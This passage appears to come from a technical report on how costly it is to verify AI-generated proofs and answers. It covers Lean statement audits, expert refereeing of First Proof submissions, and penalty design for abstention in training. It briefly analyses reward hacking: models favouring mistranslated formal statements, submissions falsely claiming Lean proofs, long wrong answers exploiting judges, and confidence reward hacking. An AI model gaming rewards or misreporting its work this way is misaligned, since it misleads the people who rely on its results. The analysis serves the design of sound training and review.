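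Careful experts can also get a statement wrong. Kallel and El Louadi cite a 2017 note by Scharf about the Kepler proof. Hales showed that balls inside a container of radius r fill at most π/√18 + c/r of it, where π/√18 is about 74%. He was supposed to show that a single number c works for every arrangement of balls, but his version lets each arrangement have its own c. If c = 2 works for every arrangement, none can fill more than 74.2% of a container of radius 1,000. If each has its own c, one arrangement might have c = 2,000, and its bound would be 274%, which rules out nothing.

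A kernel would accept a valid proof of either version, because both are legitimate statements. The mistake does limited damage here. For any one arrangement, c/r shrinks towards zero as the container grows, so the usual conjecture about all of space still follows.

Definitions can go wrong more seriously. In an example from Bastounis and colleagues, a text defines n as the smallest whole number for which x + y = n has no solution in whole numbers. There is no such n, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of whole numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets n to 0, and the kernel accepts theorems about a number that doesn't exist in the original text.

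### Can a model do the statement audit?

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can ever check whether a formal statement matches an informal question, building on an argument James Fetzer made about computer programs in 1988. To compare the two, a machine needs a formal version of the question. Somebody then has to check that this version matches the original question, which is the same problem again. The process can end only when a person judges that a formal text means what the question asked.

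Bastounis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from computability theory. No program can decide, for every equation of the kind in their example, whether there is a smallest n for which the equation has no solutions, so no program can always tell whether a text that relies on such a number has a faithful translation.

These arguments rule out a procedure that certifies every statement with certainty, but not a model that is usually right. A language model can compare the prose with the Lean code directly, without first turning the question into a formal statement. Human auditors make mistakes too, and they have no general method for deciding those equations either. The model's error rate is what matters in practice, and developers can estimate it by testing the model on statements that experts have already judged. Kallel and El Louadi object that such tests rest on earlier human judgments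 and can't certify a new statement. This is true, but developers could still use a measured error rate to judge how far to trust the model on similar statements.

The evidence so far is mixed. GPT-6 Astra identified each of the two Navier–Stokes mismatches in just over three minutes, but the prompts named the passage and said that the researchers suspected a mistranslation. Bastounis and colleagues describe their manual checking as "delicate and highly time consuming". *From Solvers to Research* discusses FormalAlign, a model that scores how well a formal statement matches its source, and concludes that such scores may reduce the effort of review but don't establish that the statement and its source mean the same thing.

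A project by Meta shows the risk of leaving the whole audit to models. In spring 2026 the company said it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, and it relied mainly on AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user, Jack McCarthy, who looked at one of the books. Meta's paper claimed to have formalised 56% of its target statements, but he could not find one without a fatal error.

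Machines can do some of the work without this risk. Kallel and El Louadi note that a program can list every definition that doesn't come from Mathlib, and they recommend using Mathlib's definitions wherever they exist. An auditor then has fewer unfamiliar terms to check. A model that flags suspicious definitions could save more time, as long as a person still reads the rest.

### When the verdict can serve as a reward

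If a person audits the formal statement before training and the prover cannot change it, running the kernel is enough to check each proof and costs almost nothing. The audit is a one-time expense, so a $2,400 audit adds 24 cents to each verdict if the prover makes 10,000 attempts at the statement. If a system answers one research question and writes its own formal statement, the audit adds the full $2,400 to the cost of checking that answer.

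Without an audit, a large share of the rewards can go to proofs of mistranslated questions. Suppose a model translates 1,000 questions and gets 100 of them wrong in ways that make them easy to prove. If the prover succeeds on 90% of those and on 10% of the 900 faithful translations, the kernel accepts 90 proofs of each kind. Half of the accepted proofs are then for mistranslated questions, even though 90% of the translations were correct.

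How much a mistranslated statement matters depends on what the developer wants to teach. A valid proof of an unintended theorem is still useful practice in proving, unless the theorem is trivial. But if the same system also writes the formal statements, and the reward depends only on whether the kernel accepts the proof, training will favour mistranslations that make the proof easier. Bessis's *The fall of the theorem economy* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who found that the attempts at First Proof's first batch included incorrect solutions that claimed to have a Lean formalisation. A developer who had rewarded that claim without checking the formal statement would have rewarded wrong answers.

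## The cost of expert review

Mathematicians write most research proofs in prose, which a kernel can't check, so an expert has to read them. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) released its first batch of ten questions in February 2026 without a grading scheme or formal review, and let the public discuss the attempts online. According to Moskowitz, in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, the organisers soon found some of the solutions nearly impossible to vet.

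*First Proof Second Batch* reports that the organisers recruited 30 referees, three for each of the ten problems. The problems' contributors suggested names, and filling the places took several rounds of invitations. Each of the 39 submissions went to two or three referees, depending on how intricate it looked. The referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June and read proofs of up to 12 pages without knowing which of the four AI systems had written them. The editors then combined the referees' reports into one verdict per submission.

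| Grade | Meaning | Submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any objections are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct, or poor writing or citations | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that takes significant work to repair | 3 |
| Reject | No clear way to save the approach | 19 |

The first two grades counted as passes, so 17 of the 39 submissions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. Some referees were unsure how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The editors told them that revisions were minor if the referee was confident that a competent mathematician could fix the error without anyone needing to review the correction. A grade of major revisions therefore meant that the proof would need another check after the repair.

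### What the verdicts cost

The length of the meeting gives a rough estimate of the labour. If all 30 referees worked eight hours on each of the two days, they spent 480 hours, or about 12 hours per submission. Each submission received two or three reports, so they wrote between 78 and 117 reports, at roughly four to six hours each. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier for a specialist, the refereeing would cost $48,000, or about $1,230 per submission. The referees received only what the organisers call modest research funding. The estimate also leaves out the editors' time and the earlier refereeing of the contributors' own solutions.

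The four systems' submissions cost $9,116 to produce, or about $234 each, so on these assumptions checking an answer cost about five times as much as producing it. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered all ten problems for $117, so checking one of its answers cost about 100 times as much as producing it.

More than half of the submissions failed, and the referees had to read those too. Counting that time, each of the 17 accepted proofs took about 28 hours of refereeing, or $2,800.

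The wrong proofs were often hard to reject quickly, because they tended to cover routine steps in detail and pass over the difficult ones. One submission on Problem 5 cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere" (it can fail on a set of measure zero). The argument depended on this difference, and the editors thought a non-expert would struggle to find the error. A submission on Problem 4 quoted a theorem almost equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's contributor, which contains no such theorem. On Problem 8, the referees spent a lot of time working out whether a "fact" missing from the cited literature might still be true. They thought it probably was, but would take substantial work to prove.

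Correct proofs could also be slow to check. One referee found an essentially flawless solution to Problem 6 "quite difficult to check line-by-line" because its technical arguments were intertwined and unmotivated. Moskowitz reports that some correct answers were so strange or clunky that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them.

Whether checking took less time than solving depended on the problem. Problem 6 came out of several months of serious work by two mathematicians, so a review of a few hours was far quicker. The contributors of Problem 7 spent about an hour on a partial result and another two or three hours failing to extend it, then found a counterexample almost at once. If reviews of Problem 7 took the average time, checking one answer took at least as long as finding the original solution. The contributors had invented the definition that the problem is about, which the referees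 had to learn first.

The wait for a review can be much longer than the reading. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, puts the usual review time for a mathematical proof at half a year or more. If a referee needs a day or even a week to read a paper, most of that half year must go on finding referees, waiting until they are free and revising the paper. First Proof shortened the wait by paying experts and bringing them together for two days, but the proofs were no easier to read. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, described the grading as "kind of a painful, thankless task."

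### How often experts agree

The editors' summaries mention referees disagreeing over the grade for only two submissions. On one attempt at Problem 1, one referee recommended minor revisions and the other considered the proof essentially flawless. On one attempt at Problem 8, the referees debated between major revisions and rejection. Neither disagreement affected whether the submission passed. However, the referees were in the same place and could ask each other for mathematical clarification, so their judgments may have been closer than those of referees working alone. Howlett reports that some answers were borderline, so he gives the best system's score as six or seven out of ten.

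Experts disagree more about work that can't be proved correct. *GDPval* (2025) describes OpenAI's test of AI systems on professional tasks. For 220 of the tasks, OpenAI had experts in the relevant occupation read the request and its reference files, then rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. OpenAI also trained a model to make these comparisons more quickly and cheaply, and its judgments agreed with the experts' 66% of the time.

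An agreement rate of 71% is lower than it sounds, because two people who flip coins agree half the time. Suppose one of two pieces of work is always really better, and each expert independently identifies it with probability a. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.71

This gives a ≈ 0.82, so a single expert picks the worse piece about 18% of the time. By the same reasoning, the automatic grader picks the worse piece about 25% of the time. The five-point gap in agreement therefore corresponds to a gap of about seven points in error rate.

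Under these assumptions, a majority vote of three experts is right about 92% of the time, but each comparison takes more than three hours of labour. The extra votes help less if the experts share blind spots. Experts may also disagree because each piece of work is better in some respects, and then no number of votes will reveal a right answer.

### Paying for an answer and paying for a verdict

The best-scoring system in First Proof's second batch was ProofCouncil, which has one model write a proof and another criticise it until the critic accepts it or the system runs out of time or money. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system cost about $350 per First Proof problem, compared with about $12 for a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro. On open problems that researchers had sent in, it cost about $213 per attempt, which would pay for only about two hours of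 a specialist's time at $100 an hour.

Schmitt and colleagues asked the researchers who had posed 30 of these problems to judge the results. They had received 21 replies when they wrote the paper:

| Researcher's judgment | Problems |
|---|---|
| Complete solution | 5 |
| Promising, but not yet fully verified | 2 |
| Useful partial progress | 8 |
| No errors, but little progress | 4 |
| Correct solution to an easier problem than intended | 2 |

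The 21 attempts cost about $4,500, or $900 for each solution the researchers confirmed as complete. The people judging the attempts knew the problems well and wanted the answers, yet nine attempts had no verdict and two had only a provisional one.

ProofCouncil's price already includes the critic, but the critic can't replace a referee. The critic accepted a proof for First Proof's Problem 8 that the referees rejected, and it rejected every version of a proof for Problem 3 that all three referees passed with minor revisions.

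A smaller project shows where a researcher's time goes. AdaBoost combines many weak classifiers into a strong one, giving more weight after each round to the training examples that the latest classifier got wrong. At a 2012 conference, three researchers asked whether these weights always settle into a repeating cycle. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (Wang, 2026) presents a counterexample, first posted in April 2026, that joins two small learning problems that compete for updates. The share of updates each problem receives tends to an irrational number, which is impossible in a repeating cycle.

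Wang developed the construction in about two weeks, using more than a hundred queries to GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Verifying it took over a month. GPT-5.4 Pro spent about 64 hours answering prompts, mostly to find the argument, with 12.5 hours spent on verification. Wang estimates that the model's output would have cost about $1,250 at API prices, the rates developers charge for programmatic access. The same money would buy only 12.5 hours of checking by a specialist who charges $100 an hour.

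Two programs did part of the checking. One verifies sixteen finite statements with exact arithmetic, and the other repeats the main inequalities in a different algebra system. But both follow the same mathematical specification, so neither would detect a mistake in it. A person still had to read the rest of the argument. Wang found the review extremely tedious because the argument is long, intricate and closely tied to these programs. The review took longer than producing the solution, mainly because the models' presentation had gaps and ambiguities.

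AI also made the proof easier to check. In later conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra helped reduce the counterexample from 10³⁰ training examples to 2,500 and halve the number of regions that needed checking. Wang concludes that this kind of collaboration mostly shifts human effort from generating arguments to verifying them. He still thinks finding the proof without AI would have taken far more total effort, since the question had been open for nearly 15 years. This is one researcher's experience, and there was no comparison project without AI.

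### The queue for expert attention

If a field has H hours of expert time a month and one review takes *a* hours, its experts can complete at most H/*a* reviews a month, however many answers AI systems produce. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* that science as a whole has the same limit, because its filters work only while the total effort needed to check all the papers stays within the community's capacity.

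Suppose the experts in a field have 200 hours a month for review, and each review takes ten hours. They can review 20 submissions a month. If 100 arrive each month, the backlog grows by 80 a month. The table shows the case where reviewers take submissions in order of arrival.

| End of month | Submissions received | Verdicts given | Backlog | Wait for the next submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 4 months |
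| 6 | 600 | 120 | 480 | 2 years |
| 12 | 1,200 | 240 | 960 | 4 years |

If every submission needs two referees, as in First Proof, experts can judge only ten a month and the backlog grows by 90 a month. Keeping up with 100 submissions a month at one review each would require five times as many expert hours, or reviews that take two hours instead of ten.

Waiting times rise even before the field reaches its limit, because submissions arrive irregularly and some take longer to review than others. In the simplest queueing model, which treats the experts as a single reviewer and both arrivals and review times as random, a submission takes on average 1/(20 − n) months from arrival to verdict when n arrive each month. That is three days for ten submissions a month, 15 days for 18 and a month for 19.

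More submissions can also mean fewer confirmed results. Suppose 25 submissions arrive each month and 44% are right, about the pass rate in First Proof's second batch. The experts review 20 of them and confirm about nine. If cheaper generation raises the number of submissions to 100 and lowers the share that are right to 22%, the field receives 22 right answers instead of 11. But the experts still review only 20 submissions, and if they can't tell in advance which are right, they confirm only four or five.

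Ma doubts that better AI will solve this problem on its own. A better generator lets one person produce many more plausible papers, while a better checker still has to examine each one. This argument is weaker if the checker is a program, because a developer can run many copies of it at once. But in the benchmarks Ma cites, automated checkers miss too many significant errors in scientific manuscripts to work as filters. Ma also notes that paper mills and careless authors can keep using unreliable systems after better ones exist.

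Another option is to make each review shorter. Ma proposes that authors publish each paper with a "blueprint" that sets out its claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions as linked parts that a reader can inspect separately. The author does this work once, and every later reader saves time. If a blueprint cut a review from ten hours to five, the reviewers in the example could give 40 verdicts a month, but the backlog would still grow by 60 each month.

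Some institutions have restricted what they accept. According to Ma, the main preprint server for computer science began requiring in October 2025 that survey articles pass peer review before it posts them. This reduces the work for the server's moderators but adds the papers to the review queues of journals and conferences.

Mathematics now has a queue of results awaiting expert review. After its Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI released hundreds of further results, and Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* describes mathematicians scrambling to assess whether they are correct and whether they matter. Formal proofs reduce some of this work because software can check them. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the Riemann proof, about 17 million lines of Lean, passed Lean's checker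 by the day after its announcement. For results in prose, reviewing capacity is limited separately in each field, because an expert in computability theory can't usually referee a proof about von Neumann algebras.

### Questions that reading cannot settle

A patient enough expert can judge a prose proof from its text and the results it cites. An expert reading a proposal for a diet or a drug can reject it because the reasoning is faulty or the drug is known to be toxic, but can't confirm that it works, because that depends on what happens to people who try it. Ma makes the related point that blueprints can only make a scientific argument easier to inspect, since outside mathematics there is no formal proof to check.

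The verifier is then an experiment. Suppose an AI system proposes a diet that is meant to reduce the risk of a heart attack over five years from 10% to 8%. A trial would assign people at random to the new diet or their usual one and compare the two groups. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two risks, 0.10 and 0.08. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 set how often the trial may reach a wrong verdict. The result is about 3,200 people per group, or 6,400 in all. At an assumed $1,000 per participant, one verdict costs $6.4 million and takes at least five years.

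With these constants, the trial will still accept a useless diet about 2.5% of the time and reject a diet that works as well as claimed 20% of the time. Cutting the false rejections to 10% means replacing 0.84 with 1.28, which raises the number of participants to about 8,600.

Participants have to follow the diet for five years, so faster computers don't shorten the trial. Several trials can run at once, but each needs its own participants. Testing 100 proposed diets separately would take about 640,000 people, or about 323,000 if all the trials shared one comparison group.

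## Theory: how large the penalty for a wrong answer should be

If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a system might earn a point by guessing but can't by abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that such scoring is one reason language models keep making confident false statements. Only one of the ten widely used benchmarks it reviews, which include SWE-bench and HLE, gives any credit for "I don't know".

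*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the paper, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. o4-mini answered almost every question, getting 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2%, got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors. Deducting 0.09 points per error is enough to put GPT-5-mini ahead.

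### From threshold to penalty

If a wrong answer loses k points, a system that is right with probability p expects to score p − (1 − p)k by answering. This beats the 0 points for abstaining when p is above k/(1 + k). To make a system answer only when its chance of being right exceeds a threshold t, the developer therefore sets

k = t/(1 − t)

Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 give penalties of 1, 3 and 9. The 2025 paper mistakenly prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds, and the journal version uses 3.

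Other scales create the same incentive. A developer can give t points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer, so that at a threshold of 0.75, abstaining earns 75% credit. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, give 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Dividing their scores by 1 − t gives Kalai and colleagues' scale. The choice of scale matters when a developer averages scores over several thresholds. On Kalai and colleagues' scale, a mistake at t = 0.9 loses nine times as many points as one at t = 0.5, so the questions with the strictest thresholds dominate the average. On Terven and colleagues' scale, it loses less than twice as many.

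The idea is much older than language models. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions when designing a character-recognition system. Chow's rule, from 1970, sets the penalty for an error at 1 and the penalty for rejecting an item at a smaller amount d. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states that, with two classes, the system should name a class only if its probability is above 1 − d. If the penalty for rejecting is 0.1, the system needs to be more than 90% sure, which corresponds to k = 9. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version in which the penalty for rejecting varies between inputs.

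Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty. Some exams for people have done this, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. A student who knows the penalty can work out when a guess is worthwhile, and an AI system that reads the penalty in the prompt could do the same.

### Adding the cost of checking

So far the threshold is a number that somebody chooses. The cost of checking can help determine it. This report adds the extension below, which doesn't come from Chow or from Kalai and colleagues.

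Suppose somebody checks every submitted answer at a cost of c. A right answer is worth V, a wrong one does harm L on top of the cost of the check, and an abstention costs nothing. On average, an attempt is worth

pV − (1 − p)L − c

This is positive when p is above the threshold

t = (L + c)/(V + L)

and the matching penalty is

k = (L + c)/(V − c)

The numerator of the last fraction is the loss from a wrong answer, including the wasted check, and the denominator is the value of a right answer minus the cost of checking it. If c reaches V, even an answer that is certain to be right isn't worth checking, so the system should never attempt the problem.

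The table applies the formula to the three kinds of answer from the earlier sections, with V = 1.

| Case | Checking cost c | Harm L | Threshold t | Penalty k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia answer that the user doesn't check | near 0 | 1 | about 0.5 | about 1 |
| Lean proof of an agreed statement | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Prose proof, review costs half the proof's value | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
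| Prose proof, review costs 90% of the proof's value | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 9 |

The values describe what happens when people use the answers, so the trivia row concerns a user who has no answer key and may act on the answer. Setting L = 1 assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, which may be about right for a pub quiz. In the journal version, Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up acronym with a false statement about how much weight a lift can carry. If a false statement about the lift does nine times as much harm as a true one does good, k rises to 9. A user who looks up every answer avoids the harm but has to do the search. If the search costs a fifth of what the answer is worth, k falls to 0.25.

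Lean's kernel rejects a wrong proof before anyone can rely on it. The 11-minute check of OpenAI's fluid proofs costs about a cent. If a proof is worth $100, an attempt is worthwhile whenever its chance of success exceeds one in 10,000, ignoring the cost of producing the attempt. If the system writes its own formal statement and a person has to audit it for $2,400, an attempt at a result worth $3,000 needs a chance of success above 0.8, and the penalty for a wrong answer is 4.

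The rows for expert review assume that the referees catch every error, so a wrong proof wastes only their time. The penalty then depends only on the ratio of the review cost c to the value V of a correct proof, so the same review can justify a much larger penalty for a minor result than for an important one. Refereeing one First Proof submission cost about $1,230 on the earlier estimate. If a correct proof is worth $12,300, the review is justified when the submission has at least a 10% chance of being right, and the penalty is 0.11. If a correct proof is worth $1,367, the submission needs at least a 90% chance, and the penalty is 9.

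When the checking cost c is close to its limit, a small change in its estimate changes the penalty k a lot. Raising c from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles k, from 9 to 19. But the threshold for answering rises only from 0.9 to 0.95, so few decisions change.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

These formulas assume that the verifier is always right and checks every answer (the penalty has to change if it checks only some). Suppose instead that it accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones. An answer that is right with probability p then passes with probability

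p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + p(1 − a − b)

The system gains a point when the verifier accepts the answer and loses k points when it doesn't, so answering pays only if this probability exceeds t. Solving for p, in another step worked out here, gives a new threshold:

p > (t − a)/(1 − a − b)

The table shows the effect of a verifier that accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones.

| Threshold the developer wants | Penalty from t/(1 − t) | Threshold the system faces | Penalty that restores the wanted threshold |
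|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.82 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.4 |

In the last row, even a system that is certain of its answer gains nothing on average by giving it. The verifier accepts nine of every ten correct answers, for a total of 9 points, and rejects the tenth, for a loss of 9. In the first row, a system can gain on average by giving an answer that is almost certainly wrong, because the verifier accepts enough wrong answers to offset the penalties for the rest. This verifier's mistakes make the system too cautious when the intended threshold is above one third and too willing to answer when it is below.

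False rejections limit how large the penalty can usefully be. An answer that is certain to be correct passes with probability 1 − b, so no answer has a positive expected reward once t reaches 1 − b. For SimpleQA, the earlier estimate was that the judge and answer key together reject 43 of 987 good answers. At that rate, a penalty of 22 would give a perfect system no higher an expected score than one that never answers. If 16% of the keys are wrong, as in the physics questions from HLE, the limit is about 5, unless the system can tell which keys are wrong. Developers who want a threshold of 0.9 on such questions need to repair the keys first, because correct answers would pass only 84% of the time.

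The last column of the table shows another remedy. To restore a threshold of t, the developer computes the penalty from a + t(1 − a − b) instead. This requires good estimates of both error rates and assumes that the rates are the same for every answer, which is often false. A wrong answer key rejects every correct answer to its question, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that model judges sometimes pass long answers that are wrong. If longer answers are more likely to pass, a system can learn to write them, which raises a above the rate the developer measured before training.

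### Penalties in group-relative training

GRPO raises a further difficulty, because it standardises rewards within each group instead of using them at face value. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) works out the advantages for ordinary training without penalties. They depend only on the share of the group that is right, here written r:

right answers: +√((1 − r)/r)  wrong answers: −√(r/(1 − r))

A penalty leaves both expressions unchanged. If a wrong answer scores −k, the gap between right and wrong scores grows from 1 to 1 + k, but the standard deviation grows by the same factor, so the two cancel. In the earlier example of eight answers with two right, the advantages are the same whether k is 0, 1 or 9. Raising the penalty therefore has no effect on a model that never abstains.

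The size of the penalty starts to matter when a group contains an abstention as well as right and wrong answers. The next table shows a group of eight with two right answers, five wrong ones and one abstention.

| Penalty k | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Advantage of the abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 1 | +1.60 | −0.73 | +0.44 |
| 3 | +1.46 | −0.76 | +0.90 |
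| 9 | +1.36 | −0.77 | +1.15 |

Raising the wrong-answer penalty k from 1 to 9 barely changes how strongly training discourages wrong answers. It mostly increases the reinforcement for abstaining, bringing it close to that for a right answer. At very high penalties, the model gets almost the same training signal for declining to try a problem as for solving it.

Standardising also moves the threshold. In a group of two, one abstention and one right answer get −1 and +1, and the scores are reversed if the answer is wrong. The size of the penalty has no effect, so training favours answering whenever the model is right more than half the time, even if k = 9 was meant to set the threshold at 90%. Larger groups reduce the distortion without removing it. With seven attempts and one abstention, a penalty of 9 produces a threshold of about 74%. The abstention gets −2.65 when all seven attempts are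 right but only +0.11 when one is wrong, because the large penalty also inflates the standard deviation.

Skipping the division by the standard deviation solves this problem. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) points out that subtracting the average alone preserves the true scale of the differences between rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) finds that, for models that predict the probability of an uncertain event, the division biases the expected advantage, which is otherwise proportional to the true one. Without the division, the intended threshold holds on average, but large penalties produce large updates. In a group without abstentions, every update is ten times as large with k = 9 as with k = 0. Terven and colleagues' scale avoids this because a right answer always scores one point more than a wrong one.

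Changing the reward for abstention instead of the penalty has the same coupling problem. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, start with rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which fix the threshold at 0.5. They tried a larger reward for abstention on questions where most attempts failed. This raised the group's average reward and so shrank the advantage of the rare right answers. Accuracy was 0.76 percentage points lower than with the fixed rewards, though in a single training run. To avoid this, they compute the advantages from the fixed rewards, then adjust only those of the abstentions.

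### Who knows the right values?

Developers can rarely put figures on V and L. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) raises this problem with cost-based methods in general, and Kalai and colleagues agree that setting the ideal penalty is impractical because it differs between problems, applications and groups of users. They argue that the threshold can be arbitrary as long as the question states it. A system that adjusts well to every stated threshold can serve users with very different needs. However, they concede in the journal version that users rarely state one.

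Moderate errors in the values do limited damage. Suppose that V = 1, checking is free and the true harm of a wrong answer is 1, but the developer assumes 0.5. The system will answer when it is more than 33% sure instead of 50%. The error only affects questions where its confidence falls between those two levels, and the worst of these attempts loses a third of a point on average.

A developer can also avoid choosing a threshold. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) have the system give an answer and a confidence s, and they add up the rewards it would have earned at all possible thresholds. It would have answered at thresholds below s and abstained, earning nothing, at thresholds above it. If all thresholds count equally, a right answer earns s and a wrong one earns s + ln(1 − s). The expected reward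 is highest when s equals the true probability of being right.

For example, a system that claims 90% confidence earns 0.90 if it is right and loses 1.40 if it is wrong. If it is right only half the time, it loses an average of 0.25 per answer, whereas it would gain 0.15 if it claimed 50%. Users then apply their own thresholds, so if reading an answer takes a referee time worth 90% of a result's value, the referee reads only the answers with a confidence above 90%.

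A poorly designed reward can, however, encourage deliberate wrong answers. One common rule gives ln(s) for a right answer and ln(1 − s) for a wrong one, where s is the system's stated confidence. A system that is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence scores −0.61 on average. It can score higher, close to 0, by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating almost no confidence. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, and they prove that rewards built by adding up thresholds don't encourage it.

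### Whether a system knows its own chances

A penalty helps only if the system can tell which of its answers are likely to be right. Terven and colleagues state that their scoring rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure this ability. Chow's rule has the same limitation. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is optimal only when the estimated probabilities are exact, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

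Overconfidence lowers a system's score more when the penalty is high. A system that is 95% confident but right only 70% of the time still gains an average of 0.4 points per answer with k = 1. With k = 9, it loses an average of 2 points per answer and would score higher by not answering. Kalai and colleagues found something similar in four leading models, which all scored below zero on SimpleQA at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the question stated the scoring rule.

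But the system needs to know less than the objection suggests. It only has to judge whether its chance of being right is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* observes that if the threshold is 0.8, it doesn't matter whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. The system can therefore be badly wrong about its exact chances and still make the right decision on most questions. Experiments would have to show whether training can teach even this much.

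### Penalties and exploration

A model may also stop attempting problems it could have learned to solve. Suppose it is right 20% of the time on some type of problem, and practice would raise this to 80%. Without a penalty, 83% of its groups of eight responses contain at least one right answer to learn from. With a penalty of k = 1, an attempt is worth −0.6 points on average, so training pushes the model towards abstention. Once it abstains 99% of the time, fewer than 2% of groups contain a right answer, and the model has little chance to improve.

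Some evidence suggests that exploration is a problem in practice. Terven and colleagues mention experiments by Jha and colleagues that varied the reward for abstaining and ran into limits on exploration in open-ended tasks. The reverse problem arises when a model rarely abstains. If it abstains 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight responses include an abstention, so at first it has few chances to learn from the penalty when to abstain.

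When checking is cheap, the developer can separate learning to solve problems from learning when to answer. For Lean proofs, the formula already gives a penalty near zero during training. The developer can add a penalty later, or leave the model unchanged and train a separate program to decide which answers to release. Asking the model to state its confidence, as Tan and colleagues do, also keeps it attempting every problem. When experts check the answers, none of these methods makes exploration affordable, because grading a single group of eight attempts would cost nearly $10,000.

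## Theory: checking only some answers, and waiting for the verdict

When experts can check only a share q of the answers (the audit rate), the developer has to decide how to score the rest. Economists have studied the same problem with crimes, tax returns and company accounts, where checking every case would cost too much.

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) assumes that people break the law when they expect to gain by it. If they care only about the average outcome, a guaranteed $100 fine deters them as much as a one-in-fifty chance of a $5,000 fine. Catching offenders requires spending on police and courts, while raising the fine costs society little. The cheapest policy would therefore be to catch very few offenders and fine them enormous sums.

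Becker also gave reasons to stop short of this. Judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very high. Huge fines that are rarely imposed also treat people who did the same thing very unequally. The estimates he cites for seven serious crimes suggest that offenders usually respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment.

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies a business owner whose profits an investor can't see without an audit. If the contract fixes in advance which reports lead to an audit, the best arrangement looks like ordinary debt. The owner pays a fixed sum, and the investor audits only when the owner claims to have too little to pay it. Auditing those claims at random can work better, because the threat of an audit keeps the owner honest even though most claims go unchecked.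 If the punishment for lying can be severe enough, the audit rate can get as close to zero as the investor likes without reaching it. Townsend assumed that audits never make mistakes.

The calculations below are new here and apply this reasoning to training. Abstentions need no audit, because they earn nothing.

### Paying unchecked answers as if they were right

Suppose every unchecked answer earns 1 point. A right answer then always earns 1. A wrong answer earns 1 if it escapes the audit and loses F points if an expert catches it. An answer that is right with probability p is worth on average

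p + (1 − p)(1 − q − qF)

This is zero at the threshold t when

F = (t/(1 − t) + 1 − q)/q

| Audit rate q | Penalty F at t = 0.5 | Penalty F at t = 0.75 | Penalty F at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 39 | 99 |
| 0.01 | 199 | 399 | 999 |

A system that maximises its average reward would respond to these penalties as Becker's theory predicts. But Becker's theory assumes that offenders know the odds, and a model in training learns about a penalty mainly by receiving it. If a model is right half the time, t = 0.5 and experts check one answer in 100, then on average 199 of every 200 answers earn 1 point and one loses 199. The average is zero, as intended, but the variance is 199, compared with 1 under full checking. The developer therefore needs 199 times as many answers to measure the average equally precisely. Experts check only one in 100 of these, but they still give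 about twice as many verdicts as under full checking, so rare audits with large penalties save no expert time in this case.

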